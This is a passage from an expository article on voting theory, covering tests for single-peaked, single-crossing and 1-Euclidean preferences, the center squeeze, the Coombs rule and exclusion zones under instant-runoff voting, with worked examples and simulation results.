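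The test fails if three of the remaining candidates are each ranked last by someone, if two candidates need the same place, or if one candidate needs to be on both sides. For example, it fails on the ballots d a b c and d c b a. The ends are a and c, and b is the next to place, but the first ballot requires b to be beside c and the second requires b to be beside a.

With m candidates and n voters, the running time is proportional to mn, which is roughly the time it takes to read the ballots. Elkind and colleagues trace the first test for single-peaked preferences to Bartholdi and Trick in 1986, whose method takes time proportional to m²n. The method makes a table of zeros and ones with a column for each candidate. Each voter has one row for their top candidate, another for their top two, another for their top three and so on, with ones marking the candidates in each group. The profile is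 single-peaked if the columns can be rearranged so that the ones in every row are next to each other.

To test for **single-crossing** preferences, the computer orders the voters by counting disagreements, which are pairs of candidates that two voters rank in opposite ways. In a single-crossing order, if voter 2 is between voters 1 and 3, the number of disagreements between 1 and 3 is the number between 1 and 2 plus the number between 2 and 3. In the three-voter profile these numbers are 9, 4 and 5, so voter 2 is in the middle.

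In the four-ballot example, voters 1 and 2 disagree about three pairs of candidates, voters 1 and 3 about three, and voters 2 and 3 about two. None of these numbers is the sum of the other two, so none of the three voters can be placed between the other two.

For a larger election, the computer picks two voters with different ballots and uses these sums to find where every other voter stands relative to them. It then sorts the voters by their number of disagreements with the first of the two, counted as negative for voters on one side of that voter, and checks that the sums hold along the whole line. This takes time proportional to mn log m. If all ballots are different, at most one order works, apart from its reverse.

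A test for 1-Euclidean preferences first checks whether the profile is single-peaked and single-crossing, because a profile that fails either condition cannot be 1-Euclidean. It then fixes an order for the candidates and expresses each ballot as a set of inequalities, with x denoting a position on the line. If a is to the left of b, a voter i who prefers a must be to the left of the midpoint between the two candidates, so x(i) < (x(a) + x(b))/2. A voter who prefers b must be to the right of it. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, either finds positions that satisfy them all or shows that none exist.

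There is one inequality for each voter and pair of candidates, but voters with identical ballots can be given the same position, so only distinct ballots need to be counted. A single-crossing profile with ten candidates has at most 46 distinct ballots and 45 pairs of candidates, so 2,070 inequalities are enough for any number of voters.

Finding Euclidean positions is difficult because a profile can be single-peaked on several axes, some of which may allow no such positions. For example, the ballots b c d a and c b a d are single-peaked on both a b c d and a c b d. No positions in the order a b c d can produce both ballots. The order a c b d works, with a at −4, c at −1, b at 1, d at 4, and each voter at the position of their favourite candidate.

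Doignon and Falmagne solved this problem in 1994. Their algorithm searches for an axis that could be added as a ballot at one end of the line of voters, with its reverse at the other end, without breaking single-crossing. Every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing has such an axis. If the profile is 1-Euclidean, any such axis will work, so the algorithm needs to try only one. Doignon and Falmagne used psychometric terms, and economists and computer scientists later developed their own tests without knowing about this one.

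| Condition | What the computer builds | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | An axis | Proportional to mn |
| Single-crossing | An order of the voters | Proportional to mn log m |
| 1-Euclidean | Positions on a line | Polynomial, using linear programming |

A polynomial-time test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. Testing for Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no such test exists. However, *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) reports that many profiles that do not fit on a plane contain a simple forbidden pattern that a computer can find quickly.

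### Measuring "nearly single-peaked"

These tests answer only yes or no, and one unusual ballot among thousands can change the answer. As real elections seldom meet a condition exactly, researchers also measure how far a profile is from meeting it. Elkind and colleagues describe several measures:

- **Deleting voters:** the smallest number of voters whose removal makes the profile single-peaked.
- **Deleting candidates:** the smallest number of candidates whose removal does so. In a looser version, a different set of candidates can be removed from each ballot.
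- **Swaps:** the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring names on the ballots that makes the profile single-peaked. One can count either the total or the most that any one ballot needs.
- **Splitting voters:** the smallest number of groups into which the voters can be divided so that each group is single-peaked on an axis of its own.
- **Width:** the size of the largest block when candidates who appear next to each other on every ballot are merged into blocks, so that the blocks are single-peaked. The measure is the smallest such size. It suits a vote on where to build a library, for example, if there are several designs for each site and voters care mainly about the site.

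With three candidates, a profile is single-peaked exactly when at least one candidate is never ranked last. The minimum number of voters to delete to make a profile single-peaked is therefore the smallest number of last places that any candidate has. In the nineteen-voter election, A had 9 last places, C had 6 and B had 4, so the minimum is 4 voters, or about a fifth of the electorate. Swapping the bottom two names on each of the four ballots that rank B last would also work. So would removing any one candidate, because every two-candidate profile is single-peaked. Candidate deletion is therefore not very informative for elections with only a few candidates.

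Some of these measures are hard to compute. For single-peakedness, finding the fewest candidates to delete takes time proportional to m³n. Finding the fewest voters to delete is NP-hard, although a fast method never deletes more than twice as many as necessary. For single-crossing, finding the fewest voters to delete is easy, but finding the fewest candidates is hard. Finding the fewest swaps is hard for both conditions. Elkind and colleagues listed the deletion problems for 1-Euclidean profiles as unsolved in 2022.

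Most of the difficulty in testing for single-peakedness comes from not knowing the axis. If the axis is fixed in advance, for example by the parties' usual order from left to right, one can count the ballots that do not fit it. A computer can also find the fewest swaps needed to make each ballot fit. Fixing the axis changes the question slightly, because the ballots might fit another axis better.

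Voter deletion is useful for studying IRV. Suppose that removing k ballots makes an election single-peaked, and that in every round the eliminated candidate trails each other remaining candidate by more than k votes. Removing those ballots cannot change who is eliminated in any round, so the single-peaked election has the same winner.

For example, suppose that in the 100-voter election one of the 38 voters with L C R instead casts R L C, which breaks single-peakedness. C is eliminated first, with 28 votes to R's 35 and L's 37, and L then beats R by 51 to 49. Both margins are larger than one vote, so L also wins the single-peaked election among the other 99 voters. Deleting a candidate to restore single-peakedness does not guarantee the same winner, because that candidate may be a spoiler.

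## Does instant-runoff voting then elect the majority's candidate?

IRV does not always elect the majority's candidate. With an odd number of voters, each of the three conditions guarantees a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head. This candidate is the favourite of the voter in the middle. But IRV repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, and that can be the Condorcet winner, even when preferences are 1-Euclidean.

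### The median voter theorem

Duncan Black proved the single-peaked version of the theorem in 1948. When an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourites from left to right along the axis, one voter is exactly in the middle. This median voter prefers their favourite, c, to any candidate further left. So does everyone to the right of the median voter, because their favourite is either c or a candidate to the right of c. Together these voters are more than half of the electorate, so c beats every candidate to its left. By the same argument with left and right swapped, c also beats every candidate to its right.

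If voters rank candidates by distance, the median voter's favourite is the nearest candidate. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2026), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, describe the theorem as a result about moderation, because any method that always elects a Condorcet winner elects the candidate closest to the median voter. IRV does not always elect a Condorcet winner, so the theorem does not guarantee that it elects this candidate.

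The proof for single-crossing preferences uses the order of the voters instead. For any two candidates a and b, the voters who prefer a are at one end of that order and those who prefer b are at the other. The group that includes the middle voter contains more than half of the voters. A majority therefore agrees with the middle voter about every pair of candidates, so the middle voter's favourite beats every other candidate head-to-head.

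This result, which Elkind and colleagues credit to Rothstein, is stronger than Black's because the middle voter's whole ranking matches the majority's. When ballots are only known to be single-peaked, the majority ranking may match no voter's. For example, the ballots a b c d, b c d a and c b a d are single-peaked on the axis a b c d, but the majority ranking is b c a d, which differs from all three.

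With an even number of voters, there are two middle voters. If they have the same favourite, that candidate is still the Condorcet winner. If not, their two favourites tie with each other, and neither loses to any other candidate. On single-peaked ballots, every candidate between these two favourites is also unbeaten. For example, if the axis is a b c d e and six voters have the favourites a, a, b, d, d and e, then b, c and d all tie with one another, although nobody ranks c first.

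In the 100-voter election with candidates L, C and R, the 50th and 51st voters both rank C L R, so C is the Condorcet winner and L beats R.

The theorem identifies the Condorcet winner, but very few voters may rank that candidate first. Suppose 49 voters rank L C R, 49 rank R C L and one ranks C L R. C beats each rival by 50 to 49, although only one voter ranks C first.

### The center squeeze

In the 100-voter election, L has 38 first-place votes, R has 34 and C has 28, so IRV eliminates C, and L then beats R by 52 to 48. But C would beat L by 62 to 38 and R by 66 to 34 in head-to-head contests, because all of L's and R's supporters rank C second. IRV never counts these 72 second choices, because L and R both stay in the race until the final round.

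In a center squeeze like this one, rivals on both sides take first-place votes from a centrist Condorcet winner, who is eliminated early. Alaska's special election of August 2022 followed the same pattern. The 100-voter profile is 1-Euclidean, and therefore also single-peaked and single-crossing, so none of the three conditions guarantees that instant-runoff voting elects the Condorcet winner.

McCune and Wilson note that, with three candidates, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes. Such a candidate is eliminated in the first round. Any other Condorcet winner either has a majority already or reaches the final round and wins it, because that round is a head-to-head contest. This holds whether or not the ballots are single-peaked.

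When three candidates remain, a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first-place votes must win. The other two share less than two-thirds, so one of them has less than a third and is eliminated first, and the Condorcet winner then beats the other head-to-head. A Condorcet winner with less than a quarter must lose. Neither rival can have a majority of first-place votes, because that rival would then beat the Condorcet winner head-to-head. Each rival therefore has at most half, which leaves the other with more than a quarter, so the Condorcet winner is in last place and is eliminated. Between a quarter and a third, the result depends on how the rivals divide the remaining votes.

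Single-peaked ballots make the condition simpler still. Only L's own supporters prefer L to C, so L can beat C only with a majority of first places, and the same is true of R. A center squeeze therefore occurs when two things hold:

- L and R each have less than half of the first places.
- C has fewer first places than either of them.

The second choices of C's supporters determine only whether L or R wins. If all 28 of them preferred R to L in the 100-voter election, C would still be eliminated first, but R would then beat L by 62 to 38.

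### Does IRV do better than plurality?

IRV's supporters often argue that it elects moderates more reliably than plurality voting does. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, support this claim by proving that with single-peaked ballots and up to four candidates, IRV elects the Condorcet winner whenever plurality does.

With two or three candidates the proof is short, because a Condorcet winner who has the most first places cannot have the fewest. With four candidates on the axis a b c d, assume that nobody has a majority of first places. The Condorcet winner must then be b or c, since an end candidate needs a majority of first places to beat their neighbour. Suppose it is b, and suppose b has more first places than a:

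1. While b is in the race, a cannot gain any votes, because transfers go only to neighbours and b is a's only neighbour.
2. So b stays ahead of a and cannot be last while a remains.
3. If a goes out, b is at the end of the axis. Everyone who prefers b to the next candidate now has b in first place, which is a majority.

Either way, b wins. If plurality elects b, b has more first places than a, which proves the result for four candidates. The converse is false. If L has 40 first places, C has 31 and R has 29, plurality elects L, but IRV removes R first, and C then beats L by 60 to 40.

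The argument breaks down with five candidates, because the Condorcet winner can have two rivals on each side. Grofman and Feld show this with voters spread evenly from 0 to 100 and candidates at 9, 29, 50, 71 and 91. C, at 50, is the Condorcet winner and also has the most first places. These are the vote shares in per cent if the tie-break in the first round removes A:

| Round | A at 9 | B at 29 | C at 50 | D at 71 | E at 91 |
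|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20.5 | 21 | 20.5 | 19 |
| 2 | out | 39.5 | 21 | 20.5 | 19 |
| 3 | out | 39.5 | 21 | 39.5 | out |
| 4 | out | 50 | out | 50 | out |

A's votes pass to B and E's votes pass to D. C, who would have won under plurality, gains no votes and falls from first place to last. B and D then tie, but neither is the candidate whom a majority prefers to everyone else.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. Grofman and Feld cite simulations by Anthony McGann in which IRV elected the Condorcet winner more often than plurality did under almost any distribution of voters along a line.

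### The Coombs rule

Grofman and Feld mainly propose that people who like IRV consider the Coombs rule, named after Clyde Coombs, who developed unfolding. It works like IRV but removes the candidate with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. On single-peaked ballots, the Coombs rule always elects the Condorcet winner.

The proof considers any round of the count in which the Condorcet winner is still in the race:

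- **Rivals remain on both sides.** Only the end candidates can come last on a single-peaked ballot, so nobody ranks the Condorcet winner last.
- **All remaining rivals are on one side.** The Condorcet winner is now an end candidate and has a majority of first places. All these voters rank the opposite end candidate last, so that candidate goes out.

The Condorcet winner therefore survives every round. In the 100-voter election, 52 voters rank R last, 48 rank L last and none rank C last. The Coombs rule removes R, and C then beats L by 62 to 38.

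Grofman and Feld judge voting methods by four criteria: simplicity, never electing a Condorcet loser, electing Condorcet winners, and resistance to strategic voting. They consider IRV and Coombs equal on the first two and prefer Coombs for electing Condorcet winners, but concede that IRV may be better at resisting strategic voting. Under Coombs, voters can try to hurt a dangerous rival by ranking that rival last. This strategy is more obvious than any that works under IRV, so voters are more likely to use it.

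Another objection is that the guarantee depends on preferences being single-peaked. If they are single-troughed, meaning that each voter likes candidates less towards some point on the axis and more again beyond it, IRV always elects the Condorcet winner and Coombs may not. Grofman and Feld give the example of American "hawks" late in the Vietnam War who preferred all-out war to withdrawal, and withdrawal to continued muddling through. They think such preferences are much rarer than single-peaked ones, since few "doves" would have had all-out war as their second choice. They also note that if opinion has two dimensions, Coombs can eliminate a Condorcet winner who has the most first-place votes.

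Grofman and Feld expect Coombs to elect the majority's candidate even if ballots are single-peaked only on balance, after opposite rankings cancel out. That is not always true. If we add 60 voters with each of the rankings L R C, C R L, R L C and C L R to the 100-voter election, the margin in every head-to-head contest stays the same, because the new ballots form opposite pairs. But C now has 120 last places to R's 112 and L's 108, so Coombs removes C first. IRV would remove R and elect C.

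The rule also needs complete rankings, or a convention for who is last on a ballot that omits several candidates. Grofman and Feld do not insist that anyone adopt it. They say that if electing Condorcet winners were the only aim, a method that checks the head-to-head contests directly would be best, though such methods are harder to explain.

Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs used real ballots from five American Psychological Association elections, filling in incomplete rankings in two ways to make ten test cases. Every case had a Condorcet winner. The Coombs rule elected that candidate in all ten, IRV in eight and plurality in five.

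### How often does IRV pass over the Condorcet winner?

For three candidates and evenly spread voters, a short calculation gives the exact rate. Suppose the voters fill the line from 0 to 1, and the candidates take random positions x < y < z on it. The candidates' shares of first places, from left to right, are

(x + y)/2, (z − x)/2 and 1 − (y + z)/2.

The central candidate's share is half the distance between the two rivals, regardless of where the candidate stands between them. A center squeeze occurs when both outer shares are below 1/2 and the central share is smaller than either.

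If y is below 1/4, no squeeze is possible. If y is between 1/4 and 1/2, the rivals' positions that produce a squeeze cover an area of (4y − 1)²/4, minus (3y − 1)²/3 if y is above 1/3. Integrating this area over y from 1/4 to 1/2 gives 7/432, and the mirror-image cases double it to 7/216. Positions with x < y < z make up one-sixth of all positions, so the probability of a squeeze is 7/36, or 19.4%. IRV elects the Condorcet winner in the other 80.6% of races.

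Even a candidate exactly at the median loses one in three such races. Two random rivals are on opposite sides of the median half the time, and in two-thirds of those races the median candidate gets the fewest first-choice votes and is eliminated.

Recent simulations cover other distributions, but they mostly report different quantities, from which one can work out only a range for how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson simulated 100,000 three-candidate elections for each of several distributions, with 4,001 voters in each election. They counted how often IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score, which is the sum of a candidate's votes in all head-to-head contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than half of the votes in each of these contests, so their Borda score is above average and cannot be the lowest. Whenever IRV elected the candidate with the lowest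 score, it therefore did not elect the Condorcet winner.

*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), an earlier paper by the same authors, gives another minimum. It counts elections in which the voters could be divided into two groups that would each elect the candidate IRV removed first in the full election. On a line, this candidate must be the central one. An end candidate can win a three-way race only with more first places than the central candidate. If this were true in both groups, it would be true in the full election, and the end candidate would not have gone out first. No other candidate can have had an overall majority of first places, because they would then have had a majority in at least one group and won it. The removed candidate was therefore the Condorcet winner.

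The same paper also supplies a maximum, since IRV can pass over a Condorcet winner only when nobody has a majority of first places. Combining the two papers gives these ranges for three candidates with complete ballots:

| Distribution of voters and candidates | IRV passes over the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| Even spread | 19.4% |
| One central peak (normal distribution) | 4.5% to 41.5% |
| Two equal camps | 8.9% to 49.0% |
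| Two camps, divided 60 to 40 | 6.5% to 43.3% |

In the simulations with two camps, each camp has its own normal distribution, and the two means are four standard deviations apart. The ranges show that the center squeeze is a non-negligible risk when opinion is one-dimensional and everyone ranks all the candidates, but they are too wide to show which distribution is worst for IRV.

### Survey-based simulations and short ballots

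*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) measures how far winners are from the median voter. It extends a 2024 study by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, who used answers to a large survey of American voters to place each state's electorate on a line. They found that IRV winners were usually much further from the median than Condorcet winners.

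McCune and colleagues placed voters according to how liberal or conservative they called themselves. Each simulated election had 100,001 voters, three or four of whom became the candidates, and the team ran 100,000 elections per state for each setting. In one version, they moved self-described centrists who leaned towards a party into that party's camp, which made the electorate more polarised. With four candidates and complete ballots, this version gave the following average distances from the median, on a line of length 1:

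| State | IRV winner | Condorcet winner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.189 | 0.134 | 41% |
| Alaska | 0.132 | 0.097 | 36% |
| Vermont | 0.067 | 0.059 | 14% |

These averages show that IRV sometimes elects someone else, but not how often. A few very distant winners could produce the same difference as many slightly distant ones.

The difference mostly disappeared when voters ranked only candidates close to them. McCune and colleagues chose the cutoff so that about a third of voters ranked just one candidate, as in real American elections. In Michigan, the winners under the two methods were then distributed almost identically. Leaving candidates off ballots at random had a weaker effect. Making voters misjudge the candidates' positions had little effect, even though it changed more than half of the ballots in four-candidate elections.

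In the 100-voter election, short ballots can make IRV and Condorcet methods elect the same candidate. Suppose L's and R's supporters rank only their favourite, while C's supporters still rank everyone. C now loses to L by 28 to 38 and to R by 28 to 34. L beats both rivals, so L is the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast, and IRV also elects L. But nobody's opinion has changed, and a majority still prefers C to L. C beats L on the ballots only if more than 10 of R's 34 supporters rank C second.

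This explains much of the convergence in the simulations. In some states, the Condorcet winner's average distance from the median almost doubled when McCune and colleagues combined short ballots with abstention and misjudged positions. Methods that elect Condorcet winners lost much of their advantage because the ballots no longer identified the majority's candidate. This result is a stronger reason to expect less from those methods in practice than to believe that IRV elects the candidate most voters would prefer.

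McCune and colleagues acknowledge that a distance cutoff may not describe real voters well. A far-left voter might still rank a moderate conservative to ensure that a more extreme one comes last.

### Is the rate lower than with unrestricted ballots?

In the usual benchmark for unrestricted ballots, every voter picks a ranking at random. *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections* (Vandercruyssen, 1999) reprints results that Samuel Merrill published in 1984 for 25 such voters. The first three rows below count only elections with a Condorcet winner, and the last row gives the share of elections that have one. All figures are percentages.

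| Number of candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV elects the Condorcet winner | 96.2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 84.8 | 77.9 |
| Coombs does | 96.3 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 81.1 |
| Plurality does | 79.1 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| A Condorcet winner exists | 91.6 | 83.4 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 52.5 |

With three candidates, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 3.8% of the random elections that have one, compared with 19.4% of elections with voters and candidates spread evenly along a line. If elections without a Condorcet winner count as failures, IRV still does worse on the line, where it elects the Condorcet winner in 81% of elections, compared with 88% of all the random elections.

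But single-peaked ballots are not in themselves bad for IRV. Suppose a large number of voters choose at random from the four single-peaked rankings L C R, C L R, C R L and R C L. Two of the four rankings start with C, so C gets about half of the first places and IRV almost always elects C. When the candidates are instead at random positions on a line, the central candidate often has much less room between the rivals and so gets fewer first places. Both electorates are single-peaked, and they differ only in how many voters hold each ranking.

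### Should first choices count for more?

Some defenders of IRV reply that the Condorcet winner does not always deserve to win. Robert Richie, whose Center for Voting and Democracy campaigned for IRV in the United States, made this argument to Grofman and Feld. He said that a median candidate may be "wishy-washy", with little first-choice support, and that such a candidate's best claim to office may be that few voters object. Grofman and Feld grant that the Coombs rule might be even more likely than IRV to elect such a candidate, since few voters rank an inoffensive candidate last.

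McCune and Wilson also question whether voters would often tolerate a winner "with the fewest votes". In a three-candidate race, any Condorcet winner whom IRV does not elect has the fewest first-choice votes.

The argument has some force when C has one first place out of 99. It has less in the 100-voter election, where C trails R by 28 to 34 and 62 voters prefer C to the actual winner. It also fits IRV imperfectly, because IRV requires no fixed level of first-choice support. If L has 49 first places, C has 26 and R has 25, IRV removes R and elects C by 51 to 49. If L and R have 34 each and C has 32, IRV removes C. C wins with 26 first places and loses with 32 because C survives the first round only if L or R has fewer.

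## Can it elect an extreme or widely disliked candidate?

IRV never elects a Condorcet loser if there are no ties. With complete single-peaked ballots, it also never elects the candidate with the most last places. If voters are spread evenly along a line, a candidate in the outer sixth at either end can win only if no candidate is in the middle two-thirds. These are IRV's main guarantees under one-dimensional preferences, but each still allows a winner whom nearly half the voters rank last.

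### The Condorcet loser

A Condorcet loser cannot win the final head-to-head round, whatever the ballots. McCune and Wilson note that ties can create an exception, depending on the rules. Suppose 34 voters rank L C R, 33 rank C R L and 33 rank R C L. C and R tie for last place. If the rules remove both at once, L wins, although 66 of the 100 voters put L last. These ballots meet all three conditions, so none of the conditions prevents this result. Breaking the tie by lot does prevent it, because whichever of C and R remains beats L by 66 to 34.

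The guarantee excludes only one candidate, and IRV can still elect the next weakest. Suppose voters stand evenly from 0 to 1 and rank five candidates by distance. The vote shares in per cent are:

| Round | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5 | 15 | 1 | 14.5 | 35 |
| 2 | 34.5 | 15.5 | out | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 34.5 | 29.5 | out | out | 36 |
| 4 | 49.5 | out | out | out | 50.5 |

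The winner, at 0.79, would lose head-to-head to any of the three central candidates and would beat only the Condorcet loser, at 0.20.

### The candidate with the most last places

Besides the candidate with the most last places, McCune and Wilson consider the "Bucklin loser" of a three-way race. Under Bucklin voting, a candidate with a majority of first places wins. If nobody has a majority, each candidate's second places are added to their first places, and the highest total wins. The Bucklin loser is the candidate with the lowest total at the stage when somebody wins.

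With three candidates and complete, single-peaked ballots, IRV can elect neither. The proof is short:

1. Let the axis be A B C. Nobody ranks B last, so A and C share all the last places, and whichever has more is last on over half the ballots.
2. A candidate whom a majority ranks last loses every head-to-head contest. This candidate is therefore the Condorcet loser, and IRV does not elect them.
3. If somebody has a majority of first places, that candidate wins under both IRV and Bucklin voting, and so is not the Bucklin loser.
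4. If nobody has such a majority, the Bucklin loser has the fewest first and second places combined. On complete ballots, this is the candidate with the most last places, whom step 2 has already excluded.

McCune and Wilson state the result for three candidates, but the part about last places holds for any number of candidates. Only the two end candidates can come last on a single-peaked ballot, so one of them is always ranked last on at least half of the ballots.

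Single-crossing ballots do not give the same protection. Suppose 4 voters rank a b c, 4 rank a c b and 5 rank c b a. The ballots are single-crossing in that order, and a wins with 8 of the 13 first places. But a also has the most last places, with 5 to 4 each for b and c. This is hardly a fault of IRV, since a majority of voters rank a first. The Bucklin half of the result still holds for single-crossing ballots. If all three candidates have first places, the ballots are also single-peaked, and if only one or two do, one candidate has a majority of first places, ties aside.

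When voters can submit any ranking, both outcomes are possible. McCune and Wilson calculate how often they occur in very large electorates under two standard models. The "impartial anonymous culture" model treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely. The "impartial culture" model has each voter pick a ranking at random, which produces extremely close elections.

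| IRV elects | Impartial anonymous culture | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|
| The Bucklin loser | 4.99% | 7.18% |
| The candidate with the most last places | 6.38% | 7.18% |
| The candidate with the lowest Borda score | 1.78% | 2.81% |

When preferences are single-peaked, the first two rows are zero. This is one of the few cases in which a one-dimensional condition rules out an erratic outcome rather than just changing how often it happens. The practical gain is smaller than it sounds, because the winner can still be ranked last on almost half the ballots, as L is in the 100-voter election.

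### Low Borda scores and low utility

Single-peakedness does not stop IRV from electing the candidate with the lowest Borda score. Suppose the voters in the 100-voter election are divided differently:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | L | C | R |
| 20 | C | L | R |
| 7 | C | R | L |
| 41 | R | C | L |

C has 27 first places and is eliminated, and L then beats R by 52 to 48. The Borda scores are 127 for C, 89 for R and 84 for L, so the winner has the lowest score. This can happen only in a center squeeze, because a Condorcet winner never has the lowest Borda score. R scores higher than L here because R has many first places, which count for two points each.

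McCune and Wilson's last definition uses positions instead of ballots. They define a voter's utility from a candidate as the negative of the distance between them, so the candidate with the least total utility is the one with the greatest total distance from the voters. They ran their simulations first with complete ballots and then with each voter having a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate, a typical rate in American three-candidate elections. The table shows how often IRV elected each kind of weak candidate, in per cent, with the results for incomplete ballots in the last column.

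| Voters and candidates | Most last places | Lowest Borda score | Least utility | Least utility, some short ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One dimension** | | | | |
| One central peak | 0 | 1.74 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| Two equal camps | 0 | 8.86 | 0.69 | 9.8 |
| Two camps, 60 to 40 | 0 | 1.68 | 3.68 | 3.7 |
| **Two dimensions** | | | | |
| One central peak | 1.27 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Two equal camps on each | 8.53 | 12.08 | 2.70 | 21.2 |
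| Two camps, 60 to 40, on each | 1.91 | 0.40 | 3.59 | 3.9 |

Some kinds of weak winner can be more common in one dimension than in two. When voters are distributed around one central peak, IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score about five times as often in one dimension as in two, but when they form two equal camps, it does so less often in one dimension.

The utility figures for complete ballots on a line are low (0.19% and 0.69%) because the electorate is nearly symmetric. In a perfectly symmetric electorate, the candidate furthest from the median voter has the greatest total distance from voters and also loses every head-to-head contest, so IRV cannot elect them. The figures are above zero only because 4,001 randomly placed voters are never perfectly symmetric.

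Short ballots remove this protection, most of all in a polarised electorate. Suppose each camp has 50 voters, and the left camp has one candidate while the right camp has two, with 30 and 20 first-place votes. IRV eliminates the candidate with 20. If 7 of those 20 voters ranked nobody else and the other 13 ranked the remaining right-wing candidate second, the left-wing candidate wins by 50 to 43, however far they are from the centre. This probably accounts for much of the rise from 0.69% to 9.8% on a line. The low rates on a line therefore depend on voters completing their ballots. The highest figure, 21.2%, comes from an electorate with two equal camps on each of two issues, so it is not evidence about one-dimensional preferences.

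In McCune and Wilson's two-dimensional simulations, plurality was much more likely than IRV to elect the candidate with the least utility. With complete ballots, methods that elect Condorcet winners elected that candidate slightly less often than IRV, and clearly less often only when the electorate was highly polarised. With short ballots, they elected that candidate about as often as IRV did.

McCune and Wilson also examined real elections. They ran the IRV count until three candidates remained and filled in short ballots in proportion to the complete ones. IRV then elected the candidate with the most last places in 19 of 325 Australian elections (5.85%) and 11 of 401 American elections (2.74%). It elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score once in each country. On the ballots as cast, it elected the Bucklin loser in no Australian elections and two American ones.

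One of the two was the 2021 race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. Robin Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037 in the final round, but fewer voters ranked Worlobah first or second than did so for either Arab or Cam Gordon. The majorities among the three formed a cycle, which cannot happen when ballots are complete and single-peaked. McCune and Wilson point out that when there is a cycle, each candidate is likely to be the weakest by some measure.

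### Exclusion zones

Simulated rates depend on the candidates' positions. In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove a guarantee that holds for any number of candidates in any positions. They define an exclusion zone as a set of positions such that, if any candidate stands inside it, the winner must come from inside it.

If voters stand evenly from 0 to 1 and rank candidates by distance, the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone of IRV. To see why, consider the point in the count when only one candidate, x, remains inside the zone:

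- **Rivals remain on both sides.** The nearest one on the left is below 1/6 and the nearest one on the right is above 5/6. The vote share of x is half the distance between these two rivals, which is more than half of 2/3, or 1/3. At least three candidates are left, so somebody has less than a third, and x is not removed.
- **Rivals remain on one side only.** Suppose they are all on the right. Everyone to the left of the midpoint between x and the nearest rival votes for x. As x is at least 1/6 and the rival is above 5/6, the midpoint is above 1/2, so x has a majority.

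While x has rivals on both sides, each round therefore eliminates a candidate outside the interval, until x has a majority and wins. The same proof works for any wider interval from c to 1 − c, with c below 1/6. So if no candidate is between 1/6 and 5/6, IRV elects the candidate closest to the middle.

No narrower interval has this property. With candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the central candidate gets 30% of the votes and each rival gets 35%. IRV eliminates the central candidate, so the winner is at 0.2 or 0.8. Beyond the edges of the zone, two rivals are too far apart to cause the elimination of a candidate between them.

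Plurality gives no comparable protection. Suppose candidates at 0.15, 0.82 and 0.85 receive 48.5%, 35% and 16.5% of first-place votes. Plurality elects the candidate at 0.15, who is outside the zone, while IRV eliminates the candidate at 0.85 and elects the one at 0.82 with 51.5%. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that any candidate not at 0 or 1 can win under plurality if enough others enter and take votes from the candidate's rivals.

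If candidates also take random positions, IRV elects someone outside the zone only when every candidate is outside it. The chance of this is (1/3)<sup>k</sup> for k candidates, or 3.7% for three and 0.4% for five. For plurality with three candidates, Tomlinson and colleagues' exact formula gives 11.3%. As the number of candidates grows, the chance approaches zero under IRV but rises toward a third under plurality, because the plurality winner becomes equally likely to come from anywhere on the line.

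They also extend Grofman and Feld's comparison of IRV and plurality. If voters are symmetric around the middle and there are at most four candidates, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner, ties aside. With three candidates, IRV cannot eliminate the plurality winner first, so a more extreme candidate could win only by beating the plurality winner in the final round. That cannot happen, because the more moderate of two candidates always wins in a symmetric electorate. With five or more candidates, the IRV winner can be more extreme than the plurality winner.

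The zone is wide enough that the guarantee still allows IRV to elect a candidate at 0.17, who is to the left of 83% of the voters, even if other candidates are much closer to the middle. By contrast, under any method that elects Condorcet winners, every interval centred on the middle is an exclusion zone, however narrow.

### How the zone depends on the voters

For other symmetric electorates, the test is whether the last candidate inside the zone always keeps more than a third of the votes. Let F(y) be the share of voters to the left of y. If the last inside candidate stands at x and the nearest rivals are at the edges, c and 1 − c, the candidate gets the voters between the two midpoints. The interval from c to 1 − c is therefore an exclusion zone if

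F((x + 1 − c)/2) − F((c + x)/2) > 1/3

for every x from c to 1/2.

Tomlinson and colleagues show that if voters are more common towards the middle, c can be the point with a sixth of the voters to its left, so the zone contains the central two-thirds of the electorate. As voters concentrate more towards the ends, the zone widens and eventually disappears. The threshold is a third of the voters to the left of 1/4 and another third to the right of 3/4, because rivals at 0 and 1 would then leave a candidate at 1/2 with only a third of the votes.

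Beyond that point, the effect reverses. Let c be the position for which a third of the voters are to the left of c/2, and suppose at least one candidate is below c and at least one is above 1 − c. The last candidate left in each of these outer groups has more than a third of the votes while anyone remains between the groups, because the third of voters nearest that end have nobody closer. IRV therefore eliminates everyone in the middle and elects a candidate from one of the outer groups.

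Their formulas give the following results for four electorates whose density changes steadily between each end and the middle:

| Voters | Result |
|---|---|
| None at the ends, most in the middle | Exclusion zone from 0.289 to 0.711 |
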